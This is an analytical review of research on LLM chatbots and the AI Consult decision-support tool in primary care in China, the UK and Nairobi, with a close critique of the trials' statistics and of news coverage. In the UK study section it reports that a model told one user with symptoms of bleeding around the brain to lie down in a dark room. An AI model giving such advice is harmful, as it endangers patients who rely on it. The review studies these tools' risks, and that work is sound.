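The doctors' results are less certain because they come from only 40 visits. Their true rate of correct diagnosis could be from 11% to 39%, and even the top of that range is far below the rate of any of the chatbots. Si and colleagues cite earlier work with simulated patients in China, India and Kenya, in which primary care providers reached the right diagnosis in 12% to 52% of visits.

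### How a chatbot can be accurate and still overtreat

The scoring rules explain much of the pattern. A consultation counted as correctly diagnosed if any diagnosis on the chatbot's list was right, and as correctly treated if any recommended medicine was in the guidelines. For example, a chatbot might tell a breathless patient that the cause may be asthma, bronchitis or heart disease, and recommend an inhaler, an antibiotic, a cough syrup and a heart drug. If the patient has asthma, the diagnosis and treatment both count as correct, but the chatbot is also marked down for recommending inappropriate medicines.

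Longer lists raise both figures. If each medicine had a 20% chance of being inappropriate, independently of the others, a doctor who prescribed one medicine would prescribe an inappropriate one in 20% of visits, and a chatbot that recommended four would recommend at least one in 59% (1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59). These rates are close to the actual ones for the Luohe doctors and ERNIE Bot, although real choices of medicine are not independent.

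When Si and colleagues counted only the first diagnosis on ERNIE Bot's list, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 55.5%. ERNIE Bot therefore named the wrong illness first in nearly half of the consultations, which is hard to square with their description of the drop as slight, though it still did better than the doctors. When they counted only the first medicine, its accuracy was 86.2%.

The doctors mostly made the opposite error, undertreatment. They prescribed an average of 0.65 medicines per visit, so at least a third of visits ended without any. Some doctors may have rightly sent a patient with angina to a hospital instead of prescribing. But they prescribed a correct medicine in only one visit in ten, and a patient who goes home with untreated angina may have a heart attack, a much greater harm than an unneeded test.

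Si and colleagues suggest that LLMs recommend too much because they are not accountable for what follows and because their training data may favour exhaustive lists. Asking more questions does not seem to be enough to prevent this, since ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 covered far more of the checklist than ERNIE Bot and overtreated at least as often on most measures.

Patients who pay out of pocket bear the cost of these habits. The researchers collected no prices, but if a test cost $5 and a medicine $2, following all of ERNIE Bot's advice would cost about $24 per visit on average, compared with about $15 for the doctors' advice. Most of the extra $9 would be spent on medicines. ERNIE Bot is right much more often, so the cost per correct diagnosis would be about $31 with ERNIE Bot and $61 with the doctors.

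That calculation assumes the patient buys everything. A person with $4 can buy two of the four medicines and may not know which two matter. In the asthma example, she could buy an antibiotic and a cough syrup but not the inhaler. She would then be worse off than if the chatbot had recommended only the inhaler, though the researchers would score both replies as correct treatment. Unneeded tests can also use up money the patient needs for medicine, and LLM advice led to unneeded laboratory tests in Kano, Nigeria. Each extra medicine can also cause side effects or interact with another.

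Overtreatment may be avoidable. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes a system that diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than general doctors and chose tests with a lower estimated cost. The system imitates a panel of clinical experts working through a case together, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

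Newer models also do better on treatment overall. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared eight doctors with a medical AI system called Doctorina and four general LLMs on 150 invented primary care consultations in Polish. Doctorina scored 89.4 for its choice of tests and 83.7 for initial treatment, while the doctors scored 66.9 and 61.2. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Doctorina on these measures, and Kimi K3 came close to both. A model can score higher by adding a step that the doctors forgot or by dropping one that the patient did not need, so these results do not show whether newer models overtreat less. Neither test took place in a low-resource setting.

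### Differences by age and income

ERNIE Bot recommended an average of 4.45 medicines to patients who said their household was well off and 3.73 to those who said it was poor. It also requested more tests for the well-off patients, 3.26 on average compared with 2.93. The scripts were otherwise the same, so the differences must be due to the information about money, chance, or both.

The researchers compared eight measures across six characteristics. With 48 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, two or three would be expected to look significant by chance, even if the chatbot ignored every characteristic. The difference in medicines by wealth would survive a correction for this (P < 0.001). The finding on age is weaker. ERNIE Bot diagnosed 82.3% of patients aged 65 correctly and 72.4% of those aged 55 (P = 0.021). Si and colleagues consider a gap in this direction reasonable, since age is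 a known risk factor for chronic illness. Patients with the more generous insurance for employees also received more medicines, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for the other characteristics. Sex, residence and registration made no clear difference.

The wealth gap is a disparity, as Si and colleagues say, but the poorer patients were not clearly worse off for it. ERNIE Bot diagnosed them just as accurately and recommended a correct medicine about as often. It gave them fewer extra medicines, so their lists averaged 3.73 medicines instead of 4.45. A doctor who knew that a patient had little money would shorten the list even more. But a model that adjusts to income might cut a necessary medicine for some other illness, and the study's two illnesses are too few to rule that out. Si and colleagues suggest testing what happens when patients give the chatbot an actual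 budget.

### When the public consults a model that does well alone

The simulated patients in China had memorized their symptoms and rehearsed under supervision, whereas real patients forget details or do not know which ones matter. The best evidence on how this affects an LLM's advice comes from a rich country, the United Kingdom. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults online and asked them to imagine one or two of ten medical situations, such as being a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

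Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in this last group searched the web or relied on their own knowledge. Each participant then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice.

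When given the full scenarios directly, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an LLM chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the LLM users named one, about 47% of the other group would have done so.

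The loss occurred in two steps. First, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, mostly because users had not given them enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the opening message left out important facts in 16 of them, though in seven of those the user supplied more later. Second, many users did not pick the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

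Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The team then replaced the human participants with LLMs that played the patient. These simulated users chose the right action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard, and the models' scores on medical exam questions predicted this no better. Tests with trained human actors, as in China, may have a similar weakness, since an actor with a complete script answers more reliably than a frightened patient would.

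The British participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical tests would carry over to real users. The results may also apply less well in poorer countries. British participants without an LLM could search the web in their own language for reliable health information. A patient in rural Kenya may have nothing as good, which would make a chatbot more useful by comparison, but may also find it harder to describe symptoms in writing or to judge which of several suggestions is right.

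## AI Consult in Nairobi: the tool and its first study

Clinicians use AI Consult while they treat real patients, whereas the diagnostic tests in Pakistan, Kenya and China used invented ones. The tool belongs to Penda Health, a social enterprise that has run low-cost clinics in Nairobi since 2012. Its 16 clinics stay open day and night, have their own laboratories and pharmacies, and receive over 1,000 visits a day. Most of them serve low- and middle-income neighborhoods, and clinical officers see nearly all the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built the tool and what happened when half of its clinicians received it. Robert Korom is Penda's chief medical officer.

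### From fixed rules to a button

Penda moved its patient records into an electronic system in 2017. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees that showed reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda ran other quality programs at the same time, so not all of the rise can be attributed to the reminders. The reminders were narrow in scope, and the clinical officers still had weaknesses in taking histories, diagnosing and managing patients.

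The first LLM version launched in February 2024. During a visit, a clinician clicked a button, chose whether to get comments on the notes, the patient's management or the whole visit, and read the reply. Penda's quality team scored 100 random replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not score one because the visit had too few notes. The team found no harmful replies, but with only 99 scored, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or about 30 harmful replies a day at Penda's volume.

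The bigger problem was that clinicians often did not press the button. Obong'o and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, found that clinicians used the tool in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%) between February and October 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% over those months. Korom and colleagues put it at about 60%, a level that clinicians presumably reached later.

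Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed 42 staff, 26 of them clinical officers. The interviewees' confidence in the tool grew with time, and their decision to use it depended partly on how complex a case seemed. The researchers concluded that clinicians' overconfidence will undermine a tool that gives advice only on request, and recommended finding other ways to bring its advice into the visit.

### What happens during a visit

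The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. When a clinician fills in certain fields of the record and clicks elsewhere, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifiers. It does this at five stages: the main complaint and vital signs (such as temperature and pulse), the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, and the treatment.

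Each stage has its own prompt, the written instructions that accompany the notes. The prompt identifies the clinician as a clinical officer in Nairobi, defines what deserves each color, and gives worked examples. Some instructions are specific to the local setting. The treatment prompt, for example, lists the antibiotics that Kenyan clinicians should use first for urinary infections and explains that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin antibiotic as its name might suggest.

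GPT-4o returns one color, a reason and a recommended action. Green, for no concerns, appears as a check mark. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the record, which triggers a new check, or leave it as it is.

In one case that Korom and colleagues reproduce, a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a vomiting child of two and a half. A blood test had shown a hemoglobin level of 9.9 grams per deciliter and unusually small red blood cells, both signs of anemia, but the clinician had not listed anemia. After a red alert flagged the omission, the clinician added iron deficiency anemia. The alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, which stayed in the record although the child had a normal temperature and a negative strep test.

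Another clinician prescribed metronidazole, a drug for certain bacterial and parasitic infections, to a 17-month-old with diarrhea whose stool test had found no parasites. After a red alert, the clinician removed the drug and kept the rehydration salts and zinc.

Every check starts a new conversation, so GPT-4o has no record of its earlier comments on the same patient. This may explain why one clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

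### Thresholds, alert fatigue and speed

Clinicians who see too many warnings start to ignore them all, including the important ones. Penda tried to prevent this problem, known as alert fatigue, mainly by rewriting the prompts. It decided that missing vital signs should trigger a red alert, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history had also triggered many red alerts in early testing. The requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to document histories very differently, so Penda relaxed the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also initially flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

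Penda first considered running the checks when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Running the checks as soon as the clinician left a field solved this but caused a new problem. If a red alert about an earlier stage appeared while the clinician was typing, acknowledging it counted as leaving the current field. The software then checked the half-written notes and could produce another red alert, which could start the cycle again. Penda's engineers found this in testing and fixed it. They also added the green check mark because, without it, clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

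After the launch, Penda's staff watched clinicians use the tool and found that replies came too slowly, partly because so many requests were running at once. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average below three seconds. Speed was also a reason for using GPT-4o instead of a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The tool uses a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which is far weaker than current models. Penda can replace it without redesigning the tool, since all the local knowledge is in the prompts. In their later trial, Agweyu and colleagues put the LLM's average running cost at $0.04 per patient.

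### How the first study worked

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 Nairobi clinics. After some clinicians left the company, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. For those without it, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The first month was a trial run in which Penda kept adjusting the tool, and the main results come from March 1 onward. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

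The study's headline total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. OpenAI gives 20,859 for the first group, which would produce the headline total, so someone probably swapped two digits. The smaller total is more likely to be right. Patients consented to the use of their data in 40,745 eligible visits, and the researchers excluded 1,166 in which clinicians from both groups saw the patient, which leaves 39,579. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

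For a chart review, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study was about an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error. This standard is strict, because a doctor could give 2 for an antibiotic that was broader than necessary and 1 for any antibiotic that the notes did not justify. A high error rate does not mean that most patients were in danger.

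### What the doctors found

Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in all four areas. The error rates in this table are approximate and follow from the published reductions:

| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Number needed to treat | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 16.7% |
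| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 4.3% |

Clinicians with the tool made about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 patients they saw, an absolute reduction of 5.5 percentage points (1 ÷ 18.1). If that is a 16% relative reduction, the error rate was about 34.5% without the tool and 29% with it. Korom and colleagues multiply the 5.5 points by Penda's 400,000 visits a year and conclude that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year. The same calculation for treatment errors gives 29,000 visits.

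These projections are probably too high. Penda recorded 87,931 visits during the study's 79 days, a rate of about 406,000 a year, so the 400,000 annual visits used in the projections seem to include every type of visit. About 36% of the recorded visits either involved no clinical officer or were of a type the study excluded, such as over-the-counter medicine purchases, laboratory test requests and routine baby care. If the tool prevents errors only in the remaining visits, the projections fall to about 14,000 diagnostic errors and 18,000 treatment errors prevented a year.

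The doctors also recorded the types of error they saw. They found inappropriate medicines in 52.3% of visits with the tool and 59.4% without it, and a probably wrong main diagnosis in 23.2% and 26.5%. Clinicians with the tool were also less likely to leave out advice to the patient or a plan for follow-up. The rate of wrong doses hardly differed between the groups. The rate of missing secondary diagnoses was about 27% in both, although the tool is instructed to show a red alert when a clinician overlooks one, as with the anemic child.

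ERNIE Bot tended to recommend unnecessary tests and medicines, so an LLM might also lead clinicians to overtreat. The doctors found unjustified tests in 15.8% of visits with the tool and 13.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and prescribing improved. Clinicians who decide what to prescribe may reject some of the tool's unnecessary suggestions, and Penda's prompts also penalize unneeded drugs and tests.

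Adjusting for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients left the results for diagnosis and treatment almost unchanged. The reduction in history-taking errors shrank to about 25%, and the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant.

All these results are process measures from a chart review. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 for those without it, so part of the improvement in history-taking may come from clinicians recording questions they had always asked. Longer notes explain the fall in inappropriate medicines less easily, because a prescription is itself a decision, although a fuller note can make the same prescription look better justified. The doctors' ratings were also imprecise, since two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

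The researchers also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the records of all the visits. Their ratings showed larger reductions than the doctors' ratings had, with treatment errors down 21.5% and 19.1% and history-taking errors down about 46%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had revised their notes in response to one LLM, and another LLM may favor such notes.

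### Did the colors mean anything?

When the last check of the diagnosis was red, the doctors rating the visits found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of them, compared with 35.3% for yellow and 20.5% for green. For treatment, the figures were 68.1%, 54.0% and 33.6%. A red alert was a useful warning, but a green check mark was weak reassurance, since the doctors still found errors in about one in five of those diagnoses and one in three of those treatments.

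For tests, the alert colors did not show where errors were more likely. The doctors found testing errors in 29.4% of visits that ended in red, 32.5% in yellow and 30.7% in green. Clinicians therefore had little reason to expect that following the alerts about tests would improve their choices. Tests were also the area where the tool reduced errors least.

### Coaching and learning

In the first weeks, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. Penda measured this by the share of visits that ended with at least one check still red, which was between 35% and 40% both in the group that could see the alerts and in the group that could not.

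Penda reviewed the alerts, judged them mostly sound, and started a campaign to get clinicians to use them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Managers sent each clinician the share of their visits left in red and their rank among peers, and many were surprised by how they compared. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicines.

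The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that coaching helps. But Penda also made the tool faster and more reliable during the first month, so the study cannot separate the effects of the coaching and the repairs. Other clinics that install the same software without the campaign may not get the same results.

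The tenth of clinicians who ignored the fewest alerts went from ignoring them in 20% of visits to ignoring none. Among those who ignored the most, the rate rose again towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspect that these clinicians had lost interest.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check at any stage was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult, and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. The first check comes before any advice on that stage, so clinicians must have changed what they wrote before seeing an alert. They may have been practicing better medicine, or they may have learned what kind of note gets a green mark. Managers ranked them on red alerts, which gave them a reason to do either. The study did not test whether the skills lasted, for example by removing the tool for a few weeks and scoring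 clinicians' decisions.

### What clinicians thought of it

At the end of the study, 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered an anonymous survey. All 36 said the tool improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. 58% were "somewhat satisfied" with the tool and 42% were "very satisfied". The 21 who did not answer may well have included clinicians who ignored the alerts, so support among all 57 was probably lower.

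The comments were more mixed than the scores. One clinician wrote that the tool "acts like a consultant in the room", and others valued it as a way to learn. Another wrote that "it improves quality but also can mislead". One clinician kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Others wanted the tool to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely, for example on meningitis and heart attacks, or to suggest locally available drugs.

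Some clinicians also found that the tool took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, a difference that would add about an hour and 40 minutes to a shift of 30 patients. Most of the difference arose in visits with many checks, where clinicians were presumably revising their notes and plans. In the later trial, however, Agweyu and colleagues found a median of 11 minutes both with and without the tool, so the delay may have faded as clinicians got used to the tool or Penda improved it.

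### What happened to the patients

Penda's staff phone patients eight days after a visit and ask whether they feel better. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.234). Similar shares of the two groups made an unplanned return visit to Penda (6.0% and 6.2%).

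The calls reached only about 38.5% of patients in each group. Patients in hospital are less likely to answer the phone, as are those who recovered quickly and went back to work, so the missing answers could hide either a benefit or a harm. The study was also too small to reliably detect a drop from 4.3% to 3.8% in the share of patients not feeling better. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require about 24,000 answers in each group, and this study had fewer than 8,000. A reduction of that size would mean one more patient feeling better for every 200 treated.

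Patients' own reports can also make good care look worse. In a further analysis, 12.3% of patients given only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those whose medicines a doctor had judged inappropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. If so, a tool that reduces unnecessary antibiotic prescribing could send more patients to another pharmacy, which would count against the tool in the follow-up data.

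Four days after this study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients at Penda's clinics in a randomized trial designed to measure patient outcomes. They found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

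## The randomized trial of AI Consult

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to find out whether AI Consult made patients healthier, which the first study could not show. Between April 22 and July 16, 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and in 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool. Both differences could have been due to chance.

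### How the trial worked

The study's statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. Each officer stayed in the same group throughout. Both groups used the same electronic record, with the LLM switched off for the control group. The researchers offered no rewards for following the tool's advice. Patients did not know which group they were in.

Research assistants screened 17,626 people and found 10,913 eligible, of whom 322 declined to take part. They excluded people who came for planned visits such as vaccinations, could not be phoned afterwards, or needed emergency care or immediate referral. Among the patients in the final analysis, 61% were aged 18 to 55, 23% were under five and only 1.5% were over 55. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many of them would probably have recovered whatever the officer did.

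Agweyu and colleagues excluded 889 patients who had agreed to take part. Of these, 570 had seen an officer who was not in the trial, 306 had seen officers from both groups, and 13 had no matching medical record. The researchers later dropped another 254 who had seen more than one officer from the same group. They call their main analysis intention to treat and write that it kept such patients, but their patient counts show that it did not. Some patients saw a second officer because they came back for a review, so the exclusions may have removed people who were recovering badly. The last step removed similar numbers from the two groups (130 with the tool and 124 without), which makes a serious bias less likely.

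Assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and called again daily if nobody answered. They lost touch with 90 patients, fewer than 1%, of whom 61 were in the tool group and 29 in the control group. At a failure rate of 2%, the extra 32 patients lost from the tool group would add less than one failure, but people who cannot be reached may be ill more often than others.

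The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It covered a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a delayed referral, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians with 10 to 16 years of experience judged the reported events. Two of them separately reviewed each event, without knowing the patient's group or seeing the tool's advice, and decided whether it counted as a failure and whether it was related to the original visit. A third physician settled disagreements.

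The researchers expected treatment to fail in 2% of control patients and enrolled enough people to detect a fall to 1%. A trial of this size could easily miss a smaller benefit.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and its sponsor was PATH, the organization behind the Rwandan study of health workers' questions. Two of the researchers, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda was developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

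### Two answers from the same data

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 of 4,654 without it. Those totals give an odds ratio of about 1.08, which slightly favors the control group. The published estimates all favor the tool:

| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw totals | 1.08 | 0.81 to 1.43 |
| Adjusted for clinic and officer (main result) | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
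| Also adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience | 0.72 | 0.50 to 1.03 |
| Combined estimate across the 16 clinics | 0.76 | 0.50 to 1.12 |

Agweyu and colleagues do not publish the figures for the raw totals, which are calculated here from their counts. The true interval for that row is somewhat wider, because the calculation treats patients seen by the same officer as unrelated. All four intervals include 1, so none of the analyses shows a clear effect.

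In the raw totals, there were about 1.5 more failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The researchers' model gives five fewer per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If the model is right, officers would have to see about 200 patients with the tool to prevent one failure.

### How adjustment can reverse a comparison

The two groups had similar ages, sexes and diagnoses, but their patients came from different clinics. At five clinics the imbalance was especially large:

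| Clinic | Patients with the tool | Patients without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 (23%) | 401 (8.6%) |
| Kawangware | 329 (7.0%) | 24 (0.5%) |
| Mathare North | 303 (6.5%) | 92 (2.0%) |
| Umoja 1 | 310 (6.6%) | 723 (16%) |
| Pipeline | 90 (1.9%) | 585 (13%) |

The percentages are shares of each group's patients. The statistician assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, and the published method does not mention balancing the groups within each clinic. Clinics had an average of six or seven officers, so chance could easily put most of a clinic's busiest officers in one group.

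This matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, for example because their patients are sicker or poorer. Suppose Zimmerman was such a clinic. In the next table the patient numbers are real, as are the totals in the last row, but the split of failures between clinics is invented:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 58 of 1,088 (5.3%) | 27 of 401 (6.7%) | 0.78 |
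| The other 15 clinics | 44 of 3,605 (1.2%) | 67 of 4,253 (1.6%) | 0.77 |
| All clinics | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 1.08 |

As in the earlier example of night and day visits, the tool group does better both at Zimmerman and at the other clinics but worse overall. This is because nearly a quarter of its patients attended Zimmerman, where treatment fails most often. Adjusting for clinic gives an odds ratio for treatment failure of about 0.77.

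Zimmerman alone could explain the reversal only if treatment failed there more than four times as often as at the other clinics, which is a big difference between urban clinics run by one company. A smaller difference would be enough if it affected several clinics. Seven of the 16, including Zimmerman, Kawangware and Mathare North, had clearly more patients in the tool group than in the control group. Together they accounted for 65% of the tool group and 27% of the control group. If treatment failed about 2.4 times as often at those seven as at the other nine, the same reversal would appear.

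### What remains unknown about the cause

Agweyu and colleagues do not comment on the reversal or publish the number of failures at each clinic, so nobody outside the team can yet check this explanation. The odds ratio is already below 1, at 0.77, in the model that adjusts only for clinic and officer, and adding the patients' age, sex and diagnosis lowers it only to 0.72. The reversal must therefore come mostly from differences between clinics or officers, or from how the model handles them.

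*Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* (Kahan, 2014) supports the idea that these differences were substantial. It reanalyzed a trial of drugs for infections around the lung at 11 hospitals. Patients' results barely depended on the hospital, and the type of model that the Kenyan team used gave the same odds ratios as an analysis that ignored hospitals. The shift in the odds ratio from 1.08 to 0.77 in Kenya would be hard to explain if clinics and officers there had all had similar failure rates.

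Kahan also explains that an adjusted odds ratio compares patients within a clinic, while an unadjusted one compares patients across all clinics. The adjusted ratio is generally further from 1, which could make a benefit look larger but would not turn an apparent harm into a benefit.

The raw totals and the adjusted estimate could differ because they weight patients differently. In the raw totals every patient counts equally, so an officer with 300 patients has ten times the influence of one with 30. The adjusted model gives each patient of a busy officer less weight, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. If a few busy officers with the tool had many failures, the raw total would rise more than the adjusted estimate. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) give the example of an imaginary trial in which a treatment improves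 a score by 5 points in three groups of 10 patients and by 1 point in three groups of 100. The average benefit is 1.4 points per patient but 3 points per group.

Kahan and colleagues warn that models like the one used in the Kenyan trial can give biased estimates when results depend on group size. With odds ratios, this can happen even if the treatment works equally well in large and small groups. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, a single trial's odds ratio ranged from 1.38 to 1.83 depending on how the analysis weighted patients and groups, and only some of the estimates were statistically significant. To measure the effect on the average patient, Kahan and colleagues recommend methods that weight every patient equally. Agweyu and colleagues do not report such an analysis.

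The researchers report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The trial had 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, too few to measure the effect at any one of them. At Kawangware, which had 24 control patients, the expected number of control failures was about 0.5. The researchers' model deals with this by pulling each clinic's estimate towards the average of all the clinics, so some of the agreement comes from the method.

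The adjusted estimate is probably the better guide, since the raw totals also reflect which officers happened to work where. But the estimate changes direction with the method of analysis, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers plan to release anonymized outcomes and their code within a year of the paper's publication in June 2026. If the data identify clinics and officers, other statisticians can count failures at Zimmerman and repeat the analysis with equal weights.

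### The "23% decrease" in news reports

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant because such cases were rare to begin with. The 23% comes from an odds ratio of 0.77, adjusted for clinic and officer, and the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Eight more patients had a treatment failure in the tool group than in the group without it, though a reader would naturally take the 23% to mean that fewer did.

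NPR's explanation also assumes that the decrease is real and that the trial was too small to confirm it. The trial could easily have produced the same result if the tool had no effect on patients.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw rates, 2.2% and 2.0%, and describes the difference as not significant. That is accurate, but without the adjusted result a reader could conclude that the tool did slight harm. Readers need both the raw and adjusted results to understand the trial.

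### Better notes, but little change in treatment

The same six physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. They tended to rate the diagnosis higher when the officer had the tool (adjusted odds ratio 1.74), along with the completeness of the notes (1.68) and the treatment plan (1.71). All three differences were statistically significant. If the physicians approved of 60% of diagnoses without the tool, for example, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean they approved of about 72% with it.

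This is stronger evidence that the tool improved the notes than that it improved the care, although Agweyu and colleagues call it strong evidence of both. The physicians worked from the written record, and the software let officers copy the LLM's suggestions into it, so a pasted suggestion could earn a higher rating without any change in what the officer did for the patient. The physicians were not told which group a record came from, but they might have recognized some from the LLM's phrasing.

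The researchers had also chosen several common conditions in advance to see whether care for them improved. In a summary published before the trial began, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), they explained that these conditions often go undiagnosed or untreated, so clear information could make a significant difference. The results were mostly flat:

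| Measure | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic decision, patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drug given after a negative test or no test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure, adults | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
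| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed, children under five | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Referral to a nutritionist | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |
| Classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

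The malaria and malnutrition results come from too few patients to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The antibiotic result is more discouraging. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and more than half of the decisions in both groups were wrong. Malnutrition diagnoses show a smaller version of the discrepancy in the main result, with a higher raw rate in the tool group but an adjusted odds ratio below 1. With so few children, this could be due to chance.

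Only the result for diabetes risk was statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool identified some of these patients as already having diabetes, which moved them out of the at-risk group and could spare them unnecessary screening. If so, the tool group should have more patients with known diabetes, perhaps 130 more if reclassification explained the whole gap. The published counts of diagnosed patients, 32 with the tool and 33 without it, do not support this explanation, but they do not rule it out because they may include only new diagnoses.

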